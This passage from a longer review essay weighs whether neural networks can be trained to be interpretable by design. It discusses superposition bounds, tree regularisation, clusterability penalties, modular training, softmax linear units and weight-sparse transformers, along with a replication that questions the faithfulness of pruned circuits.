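Rudin argues more generally that the data in problems such as loan decisions, criminal risk prediction and many healthcare tasks are too noisy to support a very complex model. Noise makes it statistically harder to tell simple and complex models apart, and she and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models then perform as well as complex ones. A related paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), reports Rashomon ratios for decision trees and linear models on 19 data sets and argues that good models make up a larger share of simpler model classes.

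How far this extends depends partly on the amount of data. If a model is right 70% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a rival that is half a point better is hard to distinguish from it. With a billion cases, the standard error is about 0.0014 points, and the difference is clear. Language is noisy too, since nobody can predict every next word, but language models train on so much text that small gains from extra complexity are detectable.

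Shah made a broader version of this objection in 2020. He said that people like Rudin, who argue that models can be both interpretable and accurate, were looking at simple, low-dimensional tasks. He agreed that people should use interpretable models for those tasks, but he did not think the finding applied to image classifiers or speech recognition, and still less to AGI. Rudin's 2026 examples of problems that don't need black boxes are mostly of this simple kind. They support the modest claim, since a small network can imitate a small decision tree or a short formula, but they are weak evidence about language models.

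### Training in a random subspace

Filan's other finding came from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). In ordinary training, gradient descent can adjust all D weights of a network independently. In these experiments it could adjust only d numbers, where d may be much smaller than D. The researchers started from random weights θ₀, chose a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and set

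θ = θ₀ + Pz

The researchers trained only z, a list of d numbers, and repeated this with larger and larger d. The network's 90% *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest d at which it reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

This can work because the solutions to a task may form a large connected surface. In three dimensions, a random plane nearly always crosses a given line, while a random line nearly always misses it. In general, a random flat subspace of dimension d should meet a solution set of dimension s once d + s reaches D, the number of weights. If a task imposes ten independent equations on a thousand weights, its solutions form a 990-dimensional set, and ten adjustable numbers are enough. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to satisfy a physical equation reached the same final loss with ten adjustable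 numbers as with all their weights, although training took longer.

Unlike the Rashomon theorem, these experiments give evidence about whether training can reach a good network under a constraint. But a random constraint doesn't make a network easier to understand. Each entry of z affects weights throughout the network, so a network with ten adjustable numbers can be as hard to understand as any other. Shah made the related point that using fewer neurons does not work as a substitute for a random subspace. He considered the result strong evidence that there are many good models, but only weak evidence that regularisation for transparency is possible.

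The experiments were designed to avoid the kind of constraint that interpretability needs. The 2018 paper explains that the subspace is oriented randomly because, if the subspace and the solutions both had structure along the axes, they could be more or less likely to meet. A constraint that makes individual neurons or weights readable has structure along the axes.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) offers some evidence about constraints of this kind by comparing random subspaces with *pruning*, in which researchers train a network, set its smallest weights to zero and train the remaining ones further. The pruned networks often reached a low loss with fewer effective parameters than random subspaces needed. So constraining individual weights can harm performance less than a random constraint does, at least on small problems and when researchers choose the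 constraint after seeing a trained network. The paper also notes that the measured dimension depends on the training procedure as well as the task.

### Spaghetti code

Dai's phrase "spaghetti code" describes a problem with interactions between parts more than with size. An encyclopaedia is long, but a reader can understand one article without reading the others. A network of a thousand modules has 499,500 possible pairs, but if each module interacts with only ten others, people need to understand only 5,000 of them. A regulariser could remove interactions that the network does not need, but not those that the task requires, and nobody knows how many a human-level system would require.

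Filan thought that intelligence has a relatively simple mathematical backbone, though not every intelligent system has to be built on it. He pointed to progress in turning relevant concepts into mathematics, such as probability theory, utility theory and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. He added that having "grown up" academically in Hutter's lab might have biased him toward this view.

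The commenter replied that calculating directly with these theories takes far too much computation. Most of the work of building an intelligent machine, the commenter argued, goes into making it efficient, so understanding one mostly means understanding its shortcuts. Filan answered that shortcuts can have a mathematical structure too, as they often do in the study of algorithms. The commenter's point seems to me the stronger one for language models, because much of what they do depends on a great many particular facts and habits of language, which a theory of ideal reasoning does not supply.

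### How much superposition saves

Superposition gives a more precise reason for doubt. If a readable network has to give every feature its own neuron, it loses whatever capable networks gain by letting features share neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calculates this gain for a simple task. The input has m features, each present (1) or absent (0), and the network must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both features are present.

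The readable solution uses one neuron per pair. The neuron for features x₁ and x₂ computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features this takes 499,500 neurons. In the superposition solution, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. To find the AND of a particular pair, a later layer averages the neurons connected to both. Other features sometimes activate these neurons, but if few features are present at once, the errors are small. As *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains, sparse inputs let a network reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations.

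Hänni and colleagues show that roughly m^(2/3) neurons are enough to compute the ANDs of m input features, even when those features are in superposition. For 1,000 features that is 100 neurons, before constant and logarithmic factors that could make the number much larger. They also prove that wide enough networks with random weights already contain the ANDs in a form that a later layer can read. Training may therefore not have to change the weights much to reach a superposed solution, which would make it less likely to reach a readable one.

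Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on the saving. For a broad class of tasks that includes choosing and computing many pairwise ANDs, a network that computes M features needs at least on the order of

√(M log M) neurons and M log M parameters

Conversely, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit. They write that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features. For 100 million features, the formula gives about 52,000 neurons if we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms. A network with one neuron per feature needs 100 million, about 1,900 times as many. Adler and Shavit conclude that avoiding superposition is infeasible without making the model significantly larger.

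However, a network's size can also be measured by the storage its parameters need. The parameter bound applies to networks of any architecture, and a readable network can come close to it. Suppose there are 100 million input features and the network must compute 100 million chosen ANDs. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 52 bits, whatever the architecture. In the readable network, each neuron computes one AND and has two connections. Recording which input each connection comes from takes 27 bits, or 54 bits per neuron. On this task, superposition therefore greatly reduces the number of neurons but saves almost no storage.

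The readable network becomes impossibly large only if engineers store every possible connection, including the zeros, which would take 10¹⁶ weights. Today's AI chips handle full tables of weights much more efficiently than scattered connections, so how practical a readable network is depends partly on hardware. It also depends on whether training can find networks with few connections. Researchers who train with mostly zero weights are trying to do this.

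These calculations assume that each feature is either present or absent and that features are rarely present together. Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and that their whole view of neural computation could be "thoroughly confused". People could also understand arrangements other than one neuron per feature. For example, someone who knew the direction of every feature might be able to follow a network in superposition. The results are therefore a reason to expect a trade-off, which counts mainly against the strong claim.

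### Two readings of the bitter lesson

Sutton's bitter lesson is a historical argument against the strong claim. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search overtook programs built around human understanding of the game. Interpretability by design may look like a repeat of the losing strategy, since it requires a network to work in a way people can understand. As computing power grows, networks without that restriction should outperform networks with it.

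Filan drew the opposite conclusion, that the lesson is a reason to let training find transparent systems. The right reading depends on how much human knowledge the regulariser contains. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights contains no knowledge of chess or medicine, while training on named concepts builds human categories into the network. The lesson gives more reason to doubt concept training. Even there, it predicts that constrained networks will fall behind, which is compatible with the intermediate claim as long as they remain useful and the gap is moderate.

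### What an impossibility proof looks like

None of these arguments proves that a method cannot exist. Machine learning does have impossibility proofs, including a well-known one about a related problem. Suppose a few independent factors, such as an object's size and colour, determine what each picture in a collection looks like. A *disentangled* representation describes each picture by a list of numbers, each of which follows one factor. In *unsupervised* learning, the computer receives only the pictures, with no information about what the factors are.

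Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no unsupervised method can do this for arbitrary data. They assume at least two factors, which are statistically independent, so that their joint density is a product:

p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d)

For any such factors, there is another set of factors that mixes all the original ones and could have produced exactly the same distribution of pictures. Mixing here means that a change in any one of the original factors changes all the new ones (Locatello, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, 2021).

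A simple case shows how this works. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow the standard bell curve, and define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The pictures could have come from z₁ and z₂ or from u and v, and it is impossible to tell which from any number of pictures. A method that recovers z₁ and z₂ is right if they produced the pictures, but its answer is completely entangled if u and v did.

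*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, notes that the theorem covers only independent factors, although the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem also covers only methods that make no assumptions about the data or the model. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that some models may naturally learn the right factors. It lists three ways to learn these factors despite the theorem: explicit supervision, implicit supervision, or built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others.

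Very little supervision can make this otherwise impossible problem solvable, without anyone naming a factor. Suppose the computer is also given pairs of pictures and told that exactly one factor differs between them, but not which factor or by how much. If z₁ rises by 1 and z₂ stays the same, u and v both rise by about 0.71. A description in terms of u and v therefore has two changes where there should be one, so the computer can reject it.

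No comparable theorem is known for interpretable training. Filan remarked in 2020 that nobody had proved such training impossible, and that a proof would be hard to find even if it were impossible. One difficulty is that "people can understand this network" has no mathematical definition, unlike disentanglement. Another is that a regulariser is the kind of built-in preference that puts a method outside the scope of the disentanglement theorem. A proof that fitting the data does not single out an understandable network would only show that training needs something extra, which supporters of interpretability by design already accept.

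A useful proof would have to rule out a whole family of regularisers, or show that no capable network is understandable in some precisely defined sense. Adler and Shavit's lower bound on the number of neurons and parameters a network needs comes closest, because it applies to every architecture. But it applies to networks with or without superposition, and does not rule out understandable ones.

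## Methods tried: penalties for complicated or entangled networks

Without a proof either way, the most direct evidence comes from attempts to train understandable networks. The most literal approach is a regulariser that penalises some measurable sign of complication. Researchers have tried penalising the size of a decision tree that imitates the network, the difficulty of dividing the network into clusters, and the length of its connections.

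### Tree regularisation

The paper on decision trees that Filan cited in 2020 was by Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*. They wanted networks that a person could simulate, which means working through every step of a prediction by hand in a reasonable time. To score a network, the computer collects its yes-or-no answers on N training examples and builds a decision tree that reproduces them. The penalty is the average number of questions the tree asks before it reaches an answer:

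Ω(W) = (1/N) Σ_n PathLength(tree, x_n)

where W is the network's list of weights and x_n is the nth example. If half the examples need two questions and half need four, the penalty is 3.

Gradient descent cannot use this penalty directly. A tiny change in one weight usually changes none of the network's answers, so the tree stays the same and the slope is zero. When an answer does flip, the path length jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the *surrogate*, to predict the path length from the weights. Its output changes smoothly, so gradient descent can use its slopes. They had to retrain it at intervals because its early training examples became less relevant as the main network's weights changed.

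The surrogate's size would be a problem in large models. It had one hidden layer of 25 neurons and took every weight of the main network as an input. For a speech network with 23,100 weights, it needed about 578,000 connections, 25 times the number of weights in the network it was scoring. A surrogate of the same design for a language model with a billion weights would need 25 billion connections.

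Most of the experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory. The largest had about 55,000 weights. Some tasks used artificial data. The others were to predict outcomes for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, and to detect stop phonemes (sounds such as "b" and "g" that block the flow of air) in recordings of 630 speakers. The researchers scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

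On the sepsis data, a moderate penalty cut the total path length for five predictions from 94 to 61 without lowering the AUC for deaths in hospital, which was 0.736, against 0.733 without the penalty. This fits Rudin's argument that complexity seldom helps with noisy data. A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees from a stronger penalty thought the one for mechanical ventilation was sensible, since it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk, which led to ideas about what was missing from the data.

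However, the trees only imitate their networks, agreeing with them on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. The figure for sepsis deaths was 81%, so a doctor who used the tree to infer the network's prediction would be wrong for about one patient in five. A tree also describes only which inputs lead to which answers. The network might reach those answers by a different computation, so even a perfect imitation would not provide mechanistic understanding. Tree regularisation supports the modest claim if understanding a small network's decisions is enough, but not if people must understand its internals.

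Shah was unimpressed by the accuracy as well. He thought the method worked only for simple tasks, and pointed to stop phonemes, where he read the results as an AUC of about 0.95 for the neural network and about 0.75 for the decision tree. The paper's own figures are less stark:

| Model for stop phonemes | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.962 | 69 |
| Decision tree trained directly on the data | 0.867 | 59 |
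| Network with tree penalty, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28 |
| Network with tree penalty, λ = 700 | 0.863 | 25 |
| Network with tree penalty, λ = 800 | 0.747 | 23 |

Shah's figure for the ordinary network was about right. His 0.75 matches the score of the network with the strongest penalty shown here, while the tree trained directly on the data scored 0.867. With a slightly weaker penalty, the regularised network reached 0.900, and its tree needed only five or six more questions. Shah's conclusion still holds, because even that network ranked 10% of pairs wrongly, compared with 3.8% for the ordinary network, on a task far easier than transcribing speech.

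Filan agreed that the method did not work very well, but replied that this was the first paper in its line and plausibly illustrated the kind of thing that might work. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) later added a version in which the network has to resemble a small tree within each of several contexts that people define in advance, so that no single tree has to cover everything. Its experiments again used toy examples and medical tasks, so they did not show whether the idea works on harder problems. The trees are also hard to understand unless their inputs mean something to people, as a patient's breathing rate does to a doctor. The brightness of one pixel means little to anyone, and the 2017 paper left such inputs to future work.

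### Clusterability

Filan's own work on modularity aimed at networks without the tangle of interactions in Dai's spaghetti code. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. For a division of the neurons into groups X₁ to X_k, they used the *normalised cut*:

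n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(X_i) adds up the connection strengths of every neuron in the group. For example, suppose four neurons in a row are joined by three connections of strength 1, and the row is split in the middle into two groups. One connection crosses the split, so W is 1 for each group. In each group, the end neuron has one connection and the inner neuron has two, so vol is 3. The normalised cut is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. Dividing it by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connections that leave it, which is a third in this example.

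A network can score well merely because a few weights are much larger than the rest, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six well-known image classifiers, all trained in the ordinary way, had lower cuts than nearly all of their shuffled copies. The differences were sometimes tiny. ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.13, while its copies averaged 4.19.

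To turn the cut into a penalty, they needed something with slopes. Finding the best division of a large graph is computationally intractable, but a computer can calculate certain numbers, the *eigenvalues*, from the matrix

L = D⁻¹(D − A)

where A lists the connection strengths and D has each neuron's total on its diagonal. If the graph falls into four separate pieces, its four smallest eigenvalues are zero, and if the pieces are nearly separate, they are close to zero. The smallest is always zero, so the researchers penalised the next three.

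They tested this on a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 12,000 weights, which classified handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The effect was clearest when they also pruned 90% of the weights. With 12 groups, the normalised cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, so the share of connections leaving a group fell from about 59% to 46%. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. They kept the network small because calculating eigenvalues was slow, but found just before publication that a coding problem had caused much of the slowness.

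A method that took less computation gave better results. Before training, the researchers randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied connections between different tags by 0.6 and connections within a tag by 4.6, which keeps the average strength the same. They then trained as usual. In a digit classifier with about 400,000 weights, also pruned, the cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, and accuracy was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. So the choice of starting weights can make the trained network more divided with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers report that neither method made convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, more clusterable.

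They wrote that they hoped clusters would make networks easier to interpret, but they did not test whether people could understand the clusters. For the modest claim, this is a step towards a method.

### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, went further and worked out what many of their networks were doing. They started from the observation that a long connection in a brain uses energy and space, while an artificial network has no notion of distance. In *brain-inspired modular training*, every neuron has a position on a plane, and the main part of the penalty adds up the length of each connection times its strength:

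R(θ) = Σ d × |w|

If the layers are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.5 between a neuron and the one directly above it adds 0.05 to the penalty, while the same weight to a neuron one unit to the side adds 0.55. Training therefore shrinks most connections to almost nothing and keeps neurons that work together close to one another. Because gradient descent can leave a neuron far from the ones it works with, the program also tries swapping neurons within a layer every 200 steps and keeps the swaps that shorten the connections.

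In one test, the network had to calculate two formulas, one using only x₁ and x₃ and the other only x₂ and x₄. The trained network split into two separate parts, one for each formula. The parts were small enough for the researchers to write down their algorithms. One approximated the square of a number by

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84 σ(1.53x)

where σ(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is the simple function its neurons apply. This gives 0.98 for x = 1 and 0.83 for x = −1. In another test, a network that had to separate two crescents of points ended up with only six useful hidden neurons. The researchers set each of its remaining weights to zero in turn and found that every one was necessary.

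These are real cases of mechanistic understanding, and they support the modest claim better than the results of any other penalty described here. Performance usually fell only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, although the loss on one formula rose about elevenfold from a very low level. The experiments also bear on whether understandable basins are narrow. When the researchers changed the starting weights by random amounts of about a millionth, training on an arithmetic task produced a noticeably different network. They suggest that training has many branching points leading to different basins. They also observed that all the resulting networks had a similar tree-like layout.

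Every experiment ran on a laptop-class processor in at most two hours. Liu and colleagues said they did not know whether the method would work for large language models. They tried it on a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models, training it to infer a multiplier from one example. Its wiring was sparse, but it encoded the multiplier in a complicated way across pairs of neurons rather than in any single neuron.

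Later researchers have extended the method. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) combined it with software that searches for circuits automatically. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a length penalty in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by trial and error, and added ways to find the resulting modules and describe what they do. This reduces the need to inspect wiring by eye, which would be impractical in a large model.

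Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced the usual loss, or measure of error, with one under which the weights for each possible answer settle at a definite point that people can interpret as the centre of that class. They used this loss to train a larger network, a version of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019), and report that its representations were more interpretable than those of the standard version. The scale is closer to that of the intermediate claim, but finding some representations easier to interpret is much less than understanding how the model works.

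### How a penalty can fall without making a network clearer

In the example of four neurons in a row, suppose we multiply the first connection by 10 and the middle one by 0.1. If the neurons turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the second neuron's activation becomes ten times larger and the middle connection shrinks it back. The network still gives the same output for every input, by the same steps. But only 0.1 units now cross the cut, and the normalised cut falls from 0.67 to 0.05. By this measure the network has become almost perfectly modular, although it is no easier to understand.

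Filan and colleagues noticed that their penalty would encourage this kind of rescaling, which they said does not make a network more modular "in any real sense". They prevented it by resetting the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every training step. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the normalised cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffling the weights of the penalised networks lowered it further, to 8.14 on average. Despite the resetting, the penalty had apparently still made the networks easier to cut by changing the sizes of the weights, since their arrangement was worse than random.

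Improving one stand-in for interpretability can also worsen another. When Filan and colleagues penalised the total size of the weights, a common way to make networks sparse, their pruned digit classifiers had a normalised cut of 10.06, compared with 8.88 without the penalty. A higher normalised cut means the clusters are less separate. Researchers could therefore disagree about which network is clearer, depending on whether they equate clarity with few connections or with separate clusters.

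A network that looks clear may not work the way it appears to. Liu and colleagues trained one to combine rearrangements of four objects, and it used nine input neurons, exactly the number they expected from a mathematical theory of such networks. Yet when they tested whether those neurons held linear combinations of the expected quantities, the best fit left 56% of the variation unexplained. In a network that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, they saw three separate modules and compared them to voters in a majority vote. A vote among three reliable modules would still give the right answer with one removed, but removing any one module cut the network's accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The penalty made the modules easy to find, but the researchers still had to work out how they combined.

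## Methods tried: sparse activations and sparse weights

Researchers have applied few of these penalties to language models. Researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI tried a simpler idea, making most of a language model's numbers zero so that people have fewer to follow. The zeros can be activations, so that few neurons are active at once, or weights, so that each neuron has few connections.

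### Softmax linear units

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. In an ordinary language model, a neuron's activation depends only on its own sum. In their version, the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(x_i) = x_i × e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

where x_i is the sum that neuron i receives. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. If a feature gives one neuron a sum of 2 and the others 0, that neuron's activation is 1.03. If the feature gives four neurons a sum of 1 each, its overall strength is the same, but each of the four activations is only 0.18. The function therefore favours features that have their own neuron over features in superposition.

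On its own, this change made neurons much easier to interpret but reduced performance to that of an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding *layer normalisation*, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. Their models, the largest of which had about 50 billion parameters, each performed as well as an ordinary model within 5% of its size.

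To measure interpretability, some of the researchers spent a minute or two per neuron looking at the text that activated it most, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They judged 60 neurons from each model, so that nine-point rise is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

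The normalisation also allowed superposition to return. In the example above, it rescales both patterns to the same overall size, so later layers receive the spread-out feature at full strength. A researcher who looks at activations before the rescaling sees only 0.18 and may ignore it. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in their trained models. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among the neuron's weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The team later added a note saying it had become more pessimistic about its measure, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to what the neuron does the rest of the time.

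Softmax linear units reduced performance little enough to meet the strong claim's standard, but they did not make the models understandable. The results also support the view that superposition is useful to language models, since performance fell when the new activation function suppressed superposition and recovered when the normalisation allowed it again.

### Training with mostly zero weights

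Zero weights are harder to get around, because a missing connection carries no signal for a later operation to enlarge. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code written by other language models. After every training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough to be kept. They started with all the weights and lowered the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The researchers also let only about one activation in four be nonzero.

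This is a constraint, so there is no λ to set. Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on the number of nonzero weights, and it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

To find out whether the sparse models were easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. Every *node*, meaning a neuron or one of the numbers that pass between layers, gets an adjustable number τ, called its mask. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the program freezes it at its average activation. The search then minimises

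task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much the circuit's size counts. As in tree regularisation, a small change usually has no effect, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve in place of the switch. They required a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed. Making a model of a given size sparser gave smaller circuits but reduced its capability. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and improved its capability.

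### Closing quotes and counting brackets

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quote mark has to close with one, and likewise for double marks. To choose the right closing mark, a model has to carry information from the opening mark to the end of the text. A language model reads text as *tokens*, short pieces such as a word or a punctuation mark, and moves information between them using units called *attention heads*. Each head calculates a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then copies an average of their values, weighted towards the best matches.

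The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quote marks of either kind, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so every token after the quote mark can attend to it in the same way. Suppose the attention score is 8 for the quote mark and 0 for each of fifty other tokens. The weights are proportional to e^8 and e^0, so the quote mark gets 98% of the attention. The head then copies the value to the last token, where a positive value makes a double mark more likely and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

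In the bracket task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One of its internal numbers is high at every opening bracket. An attention head with a query close to zero spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, so it calculates an average:

depth signal ∝ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

A second head predicts two closing brackets if this signal is above a threshold.

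This method of counting is flawed. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket in 20 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly close very long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did. They also made it predict two brackets for a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The complete network and the pruned circuit both made the error with long lists, as did dense models of similar capability. Mechanistic understanding is supposed to let researchers predict behaviour on new inputs, so these results are good evidence that they had found the real algorithm.

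However, the researchers studied only three circuits in this way, spending about a day on each, and they chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. The other two are also hard to isolate without knowing the task. The main parts of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account add another 1,217. They thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. This seriously limits the method for Filan's purpose, because developers cannot write a task for dangerous behaviour that they have not imagined.

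### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Under the intermediate claim, the total cost must be well below 100 times that of a dense model, so this method is too expensive even if understanding the finished network takes no labour.

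Better training could remove some of the inefficiency. Many neurons in the sparse models are never active, and training still computes gradients for every weight, including the zeros. The rest of the inefficiency comes from hardware, since AI chips handle scattered weights badly. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not match the speed of one working on solid blocks, because wiring that can connect any weight to any neuron takes up space.

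They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still lists this as a challenge in its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Even in small models, circuits for the more complex tasks contain nodes that serve several purposes. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful, or that much wider models might remove it. At worst, they write, capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

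In a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team says it is unlikely that anyone will ever train the most capable models this way. It hopes instead to produce a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model would be a success for the intermediate claim if the cost came down. But OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) cautions that its findings are "no guarantee" that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

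### Bridges to ordinary models

The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. Part of the loss penalizes inaccurate translations. Another part runs a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other, and penalizes any difference between its output and the dense model's.

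A researcher can then change one understandable number in the sparse model, translate the change and apply it to the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with the channel that distinguishes single from double quote marks. The dense model became much more likely to use a single mark to close text that had opened with a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

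The dense model in these tests had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Bridges would make sparse training a tool for post-hoc interpretability, so success with them would not establish that a capable network can be interpretable by design. If bridges worked, companies could keep running efficient dense models, but someone would still have to train a sparse model as capable as each one. To reduce the training required, Gao and colleagues suggest sparse models that cover only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception.

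### Whether the circuits are faithful

A replication posted on a research forum in early 2026 confirmed the basic result but raised doubts about the pruning. Its author trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them on three language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model, although only two of them did on a task about question marks. The circuits also looked understandable.

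The author then invented a nonsensical task. The correct next word was "when" after a phrase such as "when Rita was at the store," and "is" after the same phrase with a man's name. No model had learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. So finding a small circuit that does a task does not prove that the full network did the task that way, or even that it could do the task.

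Similar problems occurred with the real tasks. In one circuit, a node was negative for women's names, while in the full network the same node was positive for men's names. In another, the full network attended back to the name, but the pruned version averaged over all the tokens instead.

The author also tested the circuits on new inputs. Each prompt in this task named two people, and the model had to pick the pronoun for the first. The author pruned only on prompts that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's gender. On prompts with two men or two women, the full network was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong because they used this shortcut.

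Part of the explanation resembles what happened with softmax linear units. Pruning makes a network's activations smaller overall, so normalisation scales up those that remain. A few nodes that contributed only slightly to the right answer can then produce it by themselves. When the author kept the rescaling the same as in the full network, the circuits became much larger.

The author stressed that these results show a problem with the pruning method and are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The experiments also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues' original experiments froze them at their averages. The author thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but would have required about 100 nodes for the task of choosing between "he" and "she".

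Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest test of faithfulness, in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other text. Their finding that the circuits are 16 times smaller depends on pruning, so it needs repeating with a better method. The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger, because the complete network also made the predicted error on long lists.

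### Interpreting single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) chose individual nonzero weights at random, instead of pruning circuits, and asked when each weight matters. Their program sets the weight to zero, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and gives them to a language model, which proposes up to 100 rules, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

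To test a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculates

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above the original. Restoring it has undone three quarters of the increase, so the recovery is 0.75. To pass, a rule must have a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply must recover no more than 0.25. The rule must also apply to at most half of the text, to exclude rules that are too broad.

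The researchers tested two sparse models and two dense ones. The replication supplied one model of each kind, with the same architecture.

| Model | Rule passes on one new text | Rule passes reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
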